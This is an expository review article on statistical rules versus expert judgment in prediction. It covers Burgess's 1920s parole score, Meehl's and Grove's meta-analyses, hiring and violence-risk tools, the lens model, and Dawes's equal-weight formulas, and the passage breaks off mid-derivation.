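# Statistical rules versus expert judgment, and the case for fixing rules in advance

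## What is being compared, and how the question arose

Parole boards, doctors, employers and judges all have to predict how people will behave or what will happen to them. An expert can weigh the facts of a case in their head, or someone can put the same facts through a formula. Psychologists call the choice between these methods the problem of clinical versus statistical prediction. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually done as well as the experts or better. That record raises the practical question of whether any system that acts on rules written beforehand loses something of value when no person judges the individual case.

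### Burgess's parole study

*Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces one of the first parole formulas to a scandal. In 1926 prisoners in Illinois killed a deputy warden during an escape, and a search of the office turned up letters showing that the warden's deputy and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favors. The governor appointed a commission of outside experts. One of them, the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, went through the files of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons and sorted the men by 21 factors, including type of offense, previous record, age and work history.

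The scoring was simple enough to do by hand. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, illustrated it with work history at Joliet prison, where 28.4 percent of all parolees had violated parole. Among men with a record of regular work the rate was 12.2 percent, and among men with irregular work 24.3 percent. Both groups did better than the prison average, so every man in them earned one point. Men with only casual work (30.3 percent) or no work record (44.4 percent) earned nothing. Burgess did the same for the other factors, gave each of them equal weight, and added up the points. He then counted how many men at each score had violated parole. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reprinted the result:

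| Points out of 21 | Percent who violated parole | Men in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 76.0 | 25 |
| 5–6 | 67.1 | 85 |
| 7–9 | 43.9 | 287 |
| 10 | 34.1 | 88 |
| 11 | 22.7 | 110 |
| 12 | 15.1 | 106 |
| 13 | 8.8 | 91 |
| 14–15 | 2.2 | 140 |
| 16–21 | 1.5 | 68 |

Two prison psychiatrists had made forecasts too, marking each man as likely to violate, unlikely to violate, or doubtful. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, compared their results with Burgess's in his 1954 book, in a passage that appears in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. When they predicted success, they were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, against 76 percent for the points score. When they predicted failure, they were right 30 and 51 percent of the time, against 69 percent for the score. The psychiatrists also had an easier task, because the score covered every man while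 they could leave out the doubtful cases. Nobody knows how many they left out.

Accounts of the study disagree about its size. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports 3,000 parolees and three psychiatrists, while *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports 1,000 and two. Grove and Meehl attribute the lower sample figure to a slip in Meehl's 1954 book, which probably arose because each of the three prisons supplied 1,000 cases. Burgess did study 3,000 parolees, but the table with the best-known scores covers only the 1,000 men from Joliet.

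A more serious weakness is that Burgess tested the score on the same men whose outcomes had determined which groups earned points. Grove and Meehl consider this harmless because the sample was large and Burgess did not tune the weights. But they also believed that experts had decided which factors counted as favorable, while according to Vold, Burgess decided this from the violation rates. Meehl himself called the test "postdiction." Burgess already knew the men's outcomes when he built the score, an advantage the psychiatrists presumably lacked.

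### Judgment, rules and the facts that go into them

The psychiatrists used clinical judgment, in which a person combines the facts of a case in their head to reach a prediction or a decision. The term applies to judges, managers and admissions officers as well as doctors. It also covers groups, since Grove and Meehl count a case conference as clinical when its members reach a conclusion through discussion.

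Burgess's point score is a mechanical rule, meaning a fully specified procedure that always gives the same output for the same inputs. Such a rule need not involve statistics. Recht gives the example of a tax credit, which depends on hard limits for income and expenses that are not based on a study of past taxpayers. An actuarial rule, such as Burgess's score, is a mechanical rule based on how often outcomes occurred in past cases. Schuessler compared parole tables to the work of a life insurance statistician, who tabulates deaths at each age and projects the rates forward.

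The dispute is about whether an expert or a statistical rule should combine the information gathered about a person. Meehl argued in 1954 that gathering information and combining it are separate steps, and that treating the dispute as one between hard data and human impressions confuses them. A nurse's notes or an interviewer's rating can go into a formula just as well as a test score can.

In 1941 Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Grove and Meehl point out that many of the items were psychiatrists' own impressions, some as interpretive as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character. Wittman weighted the items by judgment, added them up, and compared the totals with the psychiatric staff's forecasts. The scale was right for 90 percent of the patients who went into remission and 85 percent of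 those who did not improve, while the staff were right for 52 and 49 percent. If anything, the comparison favored the staff, because their forecasts probably influenced the later ratings of who had recovered.

In another study that Meehl described, skilled readers of case files used notes from a first interview to rate clients on specific factors. A crude formula built from those ratings predicted the clients' later progress fairly well, and still did so, though less strongly, in a fresh sample of 47. The same readers also made their own overall predictions from the same notes, but these were worthless, and the readers did not agree with one another. The readers could evidently identify the factors that mattered but could not combine them into a useful prediction.

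A mechanical rule is only as consistent as the people who fill in its inputs. Anyone could repeat Burgess's addition of the factors, but probably not the way he sorted men into categories. One factor was "social type," with categories such as hobo, ne'er-do-well, drunkard and gangster. Vold objected that one man could easily be all of these at once, and doubted that anyone else would sort 1,000 cases the way Burgess had.

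### Hit rate and validity

Studies in this field mostly report accuracy in one of two ways. One is the hit rate, the share of predictions that prove correct. It is easy to understand but also easy to misread, as Burgess's table shows. Recht reports hit rates of 86 percent for the men classed as likely successes and 51 percent for those classed as likely failures, while Meehl had given 76 and 69 percent. Both sets of figures fit the table, but with different cutoffs. Recht counts a man as a likely success if he had at least ten points, and the table yields Meehl's figures if the cutoff is seven.

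Hit rates also need a baseline. The score classifies 75.7 percent of the Joliet men correctly with the cutoff at seven points, and 72.2 percent with the cutoff at ten. But most parolees kept their parole, so predicting success for every man would have been correct 71.5 percent of the time. The score's merit was in separating men with almost no risk from men with a high risk, which a single hit rate largely hides.

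Validity is the correlation between predictions and actual outcomes. It is 0 when the two have no linear relation and 1 when the predictions track the outcomes perfectly. It suits outcomes that come in degrees, such as college grades. In a study published in 1943, Sarbin had a clerk predict the grades of 162 University of Minnesota freshmen by putting high school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. Counselors made their own predictions from the same two numbers plus an interview, personality and interest tests, and an eight-page form. For women, validity was .70 for the equation and .69 for the counselors. For men, it was .45 for the equation and .35 for the counselors. Squaring these correlations shows that the equation accounted for roughly 20 percent of the variation in men's grades and the counselors for 12 percent. Grove and Meehl treat the difference for men as significant.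 Meehl had found no significant difference in 1954, and his earlier conclusion looks safer because the sample included only 73 men.

### From a prediction to a decision

A parole board has to decide whether to release a prisoner, and it cannot do so from a forecast alone. It also needs a goal, some view of how bad each kind of mistake would be, and a threshold, the predicted risk at which a rule switches from one action to another.

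Suppose two board members are considering a man with ten points, and both accept the table's estimate that he has a 34 percent chance of violating parole. The first thinks releasing a man who goes on to violate parole is as bad as holding a man who would have behaved. She votes for release because holding him is more likely to be a mistake. The second thinks releasing a man who violates parole is three times as bad as holding one who would have behaved. He votes to hold the man because three times 34 is 102, which is more than 66, the percent chance that the man would be held needlessly.

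The same reasoning gives each of them a threshold. If a violation is *k* times as bad as a needless detention, and *p* is the risk of violation, release is the better choice whenever

*k* × *p* < 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* < 1 / (1 + *k*).

With *k* = 1 the threshold is 50 percent, and with *k* = 3 it is 25 percent. Using Burgess's table, the first member would release the 890 men with seven or more points, and the second would release the 515 with eleven or more. They disagree about 375 men out of 1,000 even though they accept the same forecasts. Sharper forecasts would shrink that group, but parole data cannot establish how much worse a violation is than a wasted year in prison.

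Real parole boards also have more than one goal. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (1936), Burgess, by then an advocate of parole prediction, named two goals, protecting society and rehabilitating the offender. He added that a board had to consider public feeling when the community was strongly against a man, which may be legitimate but is not a prediction about his conduct.

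### Three ways to arrange a decision

The simplest arrangement is discretion, in which a person alone has the authority to decide each case on its own facts when it arises. The decision-maker chooses which facts to look at, combines them, and applies a threshold that may never be stated, all at the moment of decision. Illinois worked this way before Burgess. Harcourt (2003), in *From the Ne'er-do-well to the Criminal History Category*, describes a board that spent two or three minutes with each inmate and read little beyond the state's account of the crime. The files were so disordered that researchers sometimes needed days to get through one. In practice, discretion can involve much less careful study of each case than its defenders have in mind.

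Under the second arrangement, designers choose the goal, the inputs, the method of combining them and the threshold before any case arises, and the rule is then applied without a fresh human decision. Such a procedure is a rule fixed in advance. A clerk or a machine may still collect the inputs, but nobody checks whether the result makes sense for the person concerned. The designers still use judgment, but they use it earlier and for everyone at once. Burgess's factors included nationality and a psychiatric "personality type," and Stevenson and Cox argue that such choices carried the eugenic criminology of the period into the formula. A designer with those views could bias every score, not just the decisions of one parole officer.

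The third arrangement is a rule with human override. The designers make the same choices in advance, but a person sees the rule's recommendation alongside the case and can depart from it. The usual argument for allowing overrides is that a case may contain a rare, decisive fact that the rule leaves out, such as the broken leg in Meehl's famous example.

Illinois adopted a loose version of this in 1933. A sociologist and actuary gave the parole board each man's statistical chance of violating parole. Members also had a psychiatrist's report, a parole officer's account of the man's job and home arrangements, and a hearing with the man himself. Burgess wrote that they had to use "their own best judgment" and that the figure failed its purpose if they used it too mechanically. The board received a risk but no threshold, so it had no recommendation to overrule. In a stricter version, the rule's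 recommendation takes effect unless someone intervenes, which matters a great deal when that person is busy.

Burgess thought the new system was working. In more than 1,000 cases from one institution, violations were 24.4 percent below what the table predicted, which he attributed partly to the board's careful selection and partly to better supervision. The figures don't show how much each contributed, and violation rates may also have been falling generally. Schuessler reports that a later Illinois table also predicted too many violations, because rates had fallen at every score. A similar fall could have produced Burgess's result even if the board added nothing to the table.

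Grove and Meehl reject the claim, which many professionals would make, that the comparison is needless because they already use both methods. A researcher can learn from both case studies and statistics, but a parole board still has to combine the facts in one man's file. When the statistical table favors release and the members' instincts favor keeping him in prison, the board can follow only one of them.

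## The case for the rule: what the comparisons found

Researchers have compared expert judgment with statistical formulas for parole and many other predictions. Most studies collect an expert's prediction and a formula's prediction for each person in a group, then check both against what happened. The formula was at least as accurate as the expert in all but a small share of these studies. Its advantage was usually modest, though, and many of the studies are old or weak.

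### From Sarbin to Meehl's book

In Sarbin's 1943 study, counselors and an equation each predicted students' college grades. The counselors interviewed every student and saw the results of several extra tests, while the equation used only two numbers. Even so, the counselors only matched the equation for the women and did worse for the men. The sample was small, with 89 women and 73 men, but a large benefit from the extra information would probably still have been visible.

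Wittman's 1941 study of shock therapy produced a much wider gap. Hospital staff sorted the patients into five groups by how they had responded to treatment, and Grove and Meehl read the share of correct predictions for each group off Wittman's graph:

| Result of treatment | Scale correct (%) | Psychiatrists correct (%) | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimproved | 85 | 49 | 139 |
| Slightly improved | 46 | 34 | 31 |
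| Improved | 75 | 36 | 51 |
| Much improved | 86 | 41 | 66 |
| Remission | 90 | 52 | 56 |

The scale was right for about 81 percent of all 343 patients, and the psychiatrists for about 45 percent. The psychiatrists were only slightly more accurate than a prediction of "unimproved" for everyone, which would have been right for 41 percent. Wittman's test was also fairer than Burgess's in one respect, because the scale's weights came from earlier research and not from the outcomes of the same patients.

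For his 1954 book, Meehl had about 20 such studies to review, depending on how one classifies a few borderline cases. He counted only one, a 1953 study by Hovey and Stauffacher, as favoring the clinicians. Grove and Meehl later reclassified it as a tie because its statistics were inflated.

The book alarmed many clinicians and prompted many new comparisons. Over the following decades, the formula did significantly better in about three fifths of the studies, and the two methods were roughly equal in the rest. Grove and Meehl argue that the ties should count for the formula too, because it usually costs less. That is a fair reason to choose the formula, but it isn't evidence of greater accuracy, and it depends on someone having already built the formula and collected its inputs. In a 1986 passage that Recht quotes, Meehl wrote that no other controversy in social science had so many varied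 studies "coming out so uniformly in the same direction."

### Putting 136 studies on one scale

Counting wins and ties is a crude way to summarize research, because a tiny difference in a large study can count as a win while a big difference in a small study counts as a tie. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) instead used meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies to a common measure. They found 136 studies published in English since the 1920s that predicted human behavior or health and reported the accuracy of at least one human and one mechanical prediction. These studies contained 617 separate comparisons.

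The comparisons covered predictions of psychiatric and medical diagnosis, response to treatment, success in training, adjustment to prison or the military, parole violation and business bankruptcy. Some of the judges had probably not gone beyond high school, while others were medical subspecialists. The rules ranged from a cutoff on a single number to pattern-recognition software.

Grove and Meehl, who published an early summary of the project in 1996, explain that the team left out studies in which the two methods did not make predictions about the same people. The team also left out comparisons in which experts could decline to predict but the formula had to cover everyone, since experts would skip the hardest cases. Burgess's psychiatrists had that advantage when they marked men as doubtful. If a middle category clearly meant "maybe," the team kept the study and scored the answers as yes,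 maybe and no.

The most important restriction was that the expert had to have all the information the formula used. In most of the studies, the expert had more. This favored the expert, so it might explain why an expert won, but it cannot explain why a formula did.

Some studies reported hit rates and others correlations, so the team needed a scale that could hold both. For hit rates, they used the arcsine transformation, a standard way of making differences comparable at different levels of accuracy. In its usual form the effect is

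*effect* = arcsin √(rule's hit rate) − arcsin √(expert's hit rate).

If the rule is right 60 percent of the time and the expert 50 percent, the effect is 0.886 − 0.785, or about 0.1. A similar transformation for correlations also gives about 0.1 when the rule's validity is .57 and the expert's is .50. A positive effect favors the rule, and zero means the two methods were equally accurate.

The team counted an effect of at least 0.1 in either direction as a clear win and anything smaller as a tie, a cutoff they admitted was somewhat arbitrary. Over the middle of the range, an effect of 0.1 is a difference of nine or ten percentage points in hit rate. Recht describes it as about five points, which does not match the original and would be correct only if the expert were already right about 90 percent of the time. Some of the ties are therefore differences that a hospital or a parole board would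 care about. For example, a rule that was right 68 percent of the time would count as tied with an expert who was right 60 percent of the time.

By this standard, 63 studies favored the rule, 65 were ties and 8 favored the expert. Grove and colleagues found the rules about 10 percent more accurate on average. If that gain is proportional, a rule would be right in 66 cases out of 100 where an expert was right in 60. Some results were more lopsided than the average, and the rules' wins were very large more often than the experts' were.

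The 1996 summary gives slightly different totals of 64, 64 and 8. It represented each study by the median of all its comparisons, and the later paper may have chosen differently, though this may not fully explain the change. A shift of one study is unimportant, but the choice of analysis can change the results far more. Grove and colleagues report that the rule clearly won in 33 to 47 percent of studies, depending on the analysis, and the expert in 6 to 16 percent. The familiar tally of 63 to 8 is therefore close to the most favorable result for the rule. Meehl's estimate was slightly more favorable to the rule. In the 1996 preface to his book, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he put the experts' share at no more than 5 percent. But even on the least favorable figures, the rule won about twice as often as it lost.

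Chance cannot explain a pattern this lopsided. If the two methods were equally good, each should have won about 35 of the 71 studies that had a clear winner. Grove and Meehl call the research "almost 100% consistent," which is true in the sense that experts seldom win. But almost half the studies were ties, so saying that rules nearly always win would be misleading.

One aim of the project was to find areas where experts do better, but it found none. The eight studies that favored the expert did not cluster in one field or profession. Grove and Meehl attribute them to sampling error and to the experts' extra information. They acknowledge that someone inclined to trust experts could read the same studies as signs of a few settings where informal judgment is superior. Eight scattered results are too few to rule that out or to identify those settings.

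### Experience, training and interviews

In their meta-analysis, Grove and Meehl found that experience made little or no difference to how experts fared against the formula, after allowing for how accurate predictions were in each study overall. Years of professional schooling made no real difference either. Experience may still help experts notice relevant facts, which is a separate skill from combining those facts into a prediction.

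Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to the formula when the data included a clinical interview. This result is more surprising, because a face-to-face meeting seems to be where a person would have the greatest advantage. Studies with interviews may have differed from the others in additional ways, so the result does not prove that the interviews made the experts do worse. But it fits Sarbin's study, in which talking to every student gave the counselors no visible advantage.

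The kind of formula mattered somewhat. Formulas that gave each factor its own statistical weight did better against the experts than simple sums of raw scores. More elaborate formulas, in which one factor can change the effect of another, seemed to do better still, but Grove and Meehl trace nearly all of that difference to a single 1965 study. Goldberg tested novices and experts in that study against a very large number of formulas for reading a personality questionnaire, so it supplied a disproportionate share of the comparisons. Without it, the advantage of the elaborate formulas shrank to about two percentage points.

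### Therapists and counselors

Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, narrowed the question to mental health practitioners. They drew 92 effects from 67 studies spanning 56 years. Overall, the statistical methods were somewhat more accurate. In the most stringent studies, which supplied 48 effects, the gain in accuracy was 13 percent.

Recht reports that 52 percent of those 48 effects favored the statistical method, 38 percent were about equal and 10 percent favored the clinician, which works out to 25, 18 and 5 effects. This is close to the result for the 136 studies, but it is only partly independent confirmation, because reviews in this field tend to draw on many of the same studies.

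Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that the gap also varied with what was being predicted, the setting where the data were gathered, the type of formula, and how much information the clinicians and formulas each had. The gap was smaller when clinicians knew the base rate, meaning how common the outcome was in the whole group. Part of the formula's advantage may therefore be information that someone could give the clinician. Other explanations concern how people weigh facts, especially how inconsistently they do it.

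The team drew a milder conclusion than Meehl. They called the evidence for statistical methods "not overwhelming" and asked for "more temperance on both sides," according to *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021).

### Hiring and admissions

Employers and universities often collect test scores, interview ratings and work samples, and then let a person or a committee form an overall impression. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues measured how this last step affects the accuracy of predictions. They assembled 17 studies with 25 samples, including Sarbin's samples of men and women. As far as possible, they compared a person and a formula using the same information, and they never knowingly gave the formula more.

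Kuncel and colleagues also corrected for a problem that affects much of the earlier research. An equation fitted to one group of people picks up accidental patterns in that group, so it predicts better there than elsewhere. They adjusted the equations' validities in two ways. The first correction estimates how well an equation would predict if its designers had data on the whole population. The second, stricter correction estimates how well an equation built on one sample would predict outcomes in another. An organization that keeps refining its equation should end up somewhere between these two estimates.

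| Outcome | Samples | Expert's validity | Rule's validity, population estimate | Rule's validity, new sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Job advancement | 5 | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Grade point average | 6 | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .46 | .47 | .46 |

The rule had a clear advantage for job performance, training and grades, although the training result comes from only two samples, with 188 people in total. For advancement and the other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree, the stricter correction removed the rule's advantage but did not put the experts ahead.

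Kuncel and colleagues say the formula improved prediction of job performance by more than 50 percent, because .44 is more than 50 percent larger than .28. Squaring the two figures gives a better sense of scale. The formula accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in job performance and the experts for about 8 percent, so even the formula left about four fifths unexplained. The difference still matters in practice. The team estimates that an employer who hires three applicants in ten loses about a quarter of the benefit that selection would otherwise bring by having experts combine the information.

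Before any correction, the formula had the higher validity in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was Robertson and Hall's 1964 study of 38 graduate students, in which faculty ratings had a validity of .74 and the formula .54. Some of the formula's wins are weaker evidence than they appear. In one sample of 35 Black women from a 1974 dissertation, the equation's validity was .78 and the assessors' .35, but the equation combined six kinds of information, and with so few people it would have fitted a good deal of noise. Another comparison takes the formula's validity from one meta-analysis and the experts' from a different one, so the two methods were not applied to the same people.

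The true gap may be wider than the table shows, because supervisors' ratings are an imperfect measure of job performance, and errors in the ratings lower the validity of every prediction. Kuncel and colleagues give the example of two methods with observed validities of .25 and .30. If the ratings had a reliability of .60, the corrected figures would be .32 and .39, and the gap would grow from .05 to .07.

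### Violence and reoffending

Courts and hospitals use predictions of violence to decide whom to detain, treat or release, and the evidence once suggested that unaided experts were very poor at making them. Viljoen and colleagues recount that two reviewers in 1974 compared psychiatric predictions of dangerousness to "flipping coins in the courtroom." In 1981 the psychologist John Monahan concluded from the five studies then available that clinicians were right at most a third of the time. The American Psychiatric Association cited this research in 1983 when it argued to the Supreme Court that psychiatrists should not testify about a person's long-term dangerousness. The Court disagreed, saying that barring such testimony would be like asking it to "disinvent the wheel."

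Some of that early research was weaker than it seemed. In many of the studies nobody had recorded a prediction, so the researchers inferred one from a decision to release or hold someone. Mossman reanalyzed the earlier data in 1994 and found that clinicians were modestly better than chance at telling violent patients from nonviolent ones, but actuarial methods still did better.

By 2010 researchers had developed more than 400 risk assessment tools, which are structured lists of risk factors with instructions for scoring them. Many agencies adopted the tools believing that research had proved them better than unaided judgment. In 2021 Viljoen and colleagues checked that claim with an umbrella review, a review of earlier reviews. They found nine reviews that compared structured and unstructured predictions of offending. Six of these drew a conclusion about which method was better, and all six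 favored the structured one.

The underlying studies were poor. Of the 46 the team could assess, 65 percent dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89 percent had a high risk of bias, meaning flaws serious enough to distort the result. Only 12 compared unaided judgment directly with a risk assessment tool in the same group of people. More than half looked at unaided judgment alone, so reviewers had to compare it with tools that other researchers had tested on different people.

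Several of these flaws could have exaggerated the case for the rule:

- Only a third of the studies measured an explicit judgment of risk. In 41 percent, the researchers treated a legal decision as if it were a prediction. A judge may hold someone because the offense was grave, or release someone because the jail is full, and neither choice is a forecast.
- Professionals usually made their judgments as part of their ordinary work, while researchers always did the structured scoring for research alone. A clinician who thinks a patient is dangerous may increase supervision and prevent the violence, which would make a sound prediction look wrong.
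- In nine of the ten studies that used a statistical model, nobody had tested the model on a fresh sample.

Mossman's review shows how much the last flaw can matter. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Chance would give an AUC of .50. Models averaged .89 in the samples used to build them but .71 in new samples, losing nearly half of their apparent advantage over chance.

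Viljoen and colleagues still expected tools to prove more accurate, but they complained that nobody had properly shown it. Newer experiments had not settled the question either. In 2018 Dressel and Farid showed short descriptions of real defendants to people recruited online, whose predictions were about as accurate as those of COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool. But these participants learned after each of 50 predictions whether they had been right, which practicing professionals seldom do. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 without feedback, the tools did significantly better than the participants.

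The team then carried out the review it had called for, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025). It registered its plan in advance and included only studies that compared tools directly with unaided judgment. The 31 studies covered 169 effects and 45,673 risk judgments. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgments did. The result held after accounting for risk of bias, and across populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome.

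This is better evidence than the older reviews could offer, because it removes the worst indirect comparisons and the tools still do better. However, "significantly better" means only that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so it may still be small.

A tool can outperform an expert and still not be accurate enough to act on by itself. According to a Palo Alto University summary of recent meta-analyses, an average of 41 percent of the people classified as high risk by tools for violent offending go on to commit a violent offense. Detaining everyone in that category would mean holding 59 people who would not have been violent for every 41 who would. The tools' low-risk classifications are much more reliable, with 91 percent proving correct, partly because most people do not commit violent offenses anyway.

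### Where the record applies

The large reviews cover many subjects but often include few studies of any one. In 2014 the legal scholar Sonja Starr objected that most of the comparisons came from settings such as medical diagnosis and business failure, and that there was "no persuasive evidence" that tools predict reoffending better than judges do. She had a point at the time. Viljoen and colleagues found that hundreds of papers on risk assessment cite the reviews from 2000 and 2006 in support of structured tools, yet each of those reviews included ten or fewer studies of offending. Those studies tested statistical models built for research rather than the tools agencies were using. The 2025 review has since answered much of her objection for clinicians and other professionals who assess risk.

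The comparisons also all involve questions with a short list of possible answers and a fixed set of data, such as whether a prisoner will violate parole. Recht points out that Meehl limited his claim to questions of this kind. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. None of these studies measured, for example, how well a therapist can work out why a patient has stopped eating.

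Even for questions that fit the format, how well statistical rules do against experts can vary by field. In medicine, *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, a review of 41 studies, found that clinicians predicted patients' outcomes as well as statistical models did, and sometimes better, although 39 of the studies had a high risk of bias.

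## Why a simple formula can beat an expert who sees more

The experts in these comparisons usually had more information than the formula, but it rarely helped, probably because people combine information poorly. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe an example, a study by Einhorn, in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (1993). Pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then untreatable. They rated nine features of each slide and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' own nine ratings predicted survival modestly well.

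### The lens model

Psychologists explain such results with the lens model, which grew out of work by Egon Brunswik in the 1950s. Suppose an admissions officer predicts how well applicants will do in graduate school from a test score, college grades and a rating of their recommendation letters. These three facts are the cues. The analysis then has four steps:

1. An analyst takes the officer's predictions for many applicants and finds the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to reproducing them. This gives the officer's weights. She need not do any arithmetic in her head, because the sum only has to mimic her predictions.
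2. The analyst finds a second weighted sum, the one that comes closest to the students' actual results. This gives the best weights.
3. The analyst compares the two sums to see whether the officer gives each cue about the right importance.
4. The analyst compares the officer's predictions with her own weighted sum to see how consistent she is. If she stresses grades on Monday and letters on Friday, her predictions will fit the sum poorly.

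One equation puts these pieces together:

accuracy = *G* × *Re* × *Rs* + *C* × √(1 − *Re*²) × √(1 − *Rs*²)

Accuracy here means validity, and the four symbols are correlations too:

- *Re* is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum. It measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues.
- *Rs* is the correlation between the officer's predictions and her own weighted sum. It measures her consistency.
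- *G* is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It measures how well her weights match the best ones.
- *C* is the correlation between two sets of leftovers, the part of the outcomes that the best sum misses and the part of her predictions that her own sum misses. It is positive if she tends to depart from her usual pattern in the right direction, perhaps because she noticed a fact outside the cues or a telling combination of them.

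The square roots measure how much is left over on each side. Now suppose that *Re* = 0.6, *Rs* = 0.8, *G* = 0.8 and *C* = 0. The second half of the equation disappears, and three predictions are worth comparing:

- The officer herself scores 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.384.
- A formula that copies her average weights is perfectly consistent, so *Rs* becomes 1 and the score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.
- The best formula also has the right weights, so *G* becomes 1 and the score is 0.60.

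Her imperfect weights lower her accuracy from 0.60 to 0.48, and her inconsistency lowers it further to 0.384. The remaining gap between 0.60 and 1 comes from things that no weighted sum of these cues can predict, such as an illness in the second year.

The officer may also have interviewed every applicant. With *C* at zero, reacting to what she learned in the interviews would change her predictions without bringing them closer to the truth. That would lower her *Rs* and make her less accurate than if she had skipped the interviews. This may be why Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse against formulas when the data included an interview.

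### Formulas that imitate the expert

The example implies that a formula that merely imitates an expert could predict better than the expert, even if nobody has any data on outcomes. *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested this with 29 clinical psychologists who had each judged 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only a patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Meehl had originally chosen this task because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on the pattern among the scores. If they were right, a weighted sum of the scores should have been a poor substitute for an expert.

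For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights that best reproduced the ratings and applied them to every patient. He did not use the patients' diagnoses to build these models. The typical psychologist had a validity of .28 and the typical model .31. Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, and the other four were about as accurate.

The gain was small because two effects nearly canceled out. Perfect consistency added about .07, but the weighted sums missed some real insight that the psychologists had (an average *C* of .08), and losing it subtracted about .05.

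When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, 72 percent of the models still did better than the psychologists they were modeled on.

A model that imitates an expert is also limited, because it copies the expert's mistaken weights along with the sound ones. The best of the 29 models reached .43. A formula that simply added three of the MMPI scores and subtracted two others reached .44, and the best possible weights reached .46.

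Later reviews found the same effect, though it was weaker for experts. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. People's average validity was .55, while models of the same people averaged .64. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises with novices, and the analysis did not test the models on new cases. (The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ slightly.)

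*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) included only tasks that resembled real decisions and left out studies in which the judges received feedback. The model was more accurate than the judge in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain in validity of .07. Replacing novices with their models raised validity by .12, but replacing experts raised it by only .03, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a smaller set of tasks for measurement error, the average gain rose to .23 and was slightly larger for experts than for novices. The models' advantage over novices therefore looks secure, but their advantage over experts depends on the method of analysis.

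### Equal weights and random weights

Goldberg's result suggests that experts have sound weights and apply them badly. Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the experts' particular weights contribute little to a formula's accuracy. He and a colleague, Corrigan, had taken five sets of data and replaced the experts' weights with random ones, drawing 10,000 sets of weights for each task. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favor. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. Both times they first put the cues on a common scale, since otherwise a test score in the hundreds would far outweigh a grade average between 3 and 4.

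| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Graduate grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
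| Values assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

On average, random weights did about as well as the weights copied from the judges, and equal weights did better than the copied weights in all five tasks. The judges' main contribution was evidently knowing whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction.

Equal weights also did better than statistically fitted weights in three of the four tasks that allow the comparison. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes estimated that they need 15 or 20 cases per cue before they are worth using. Goldberg's sample of 861 patients was more than enough, and fitted weights did clearly better in that task.

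The .19 for faculty ratings in the table calls for caution because it comes from an admissions committee's scores for only 23 students, all of whom had been good enough to get in. Differences among such students are harder to predict than differences among all applicants.

In the ellipse study, experimenters gave each ellipse a value by multiplying its size, shape and shade in pairs and adding the products, so no weighted sum could match the values exactly. An equally weighted sum still had a correlation of .97 with them, because increasing any one feature always increased the value.

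Rough weights lose so little because formulas with different weights tend to rank people in much the same order. Take two cues, *X* and *Y*, on a common scale. One formula is *X* + 2*Y* and the other is 2*X* + *Y*, so they disagree completely about which cue deserves double weight. If *r* is the correlation between the cues, the correlation between the two formulas is

(4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 4*r*).

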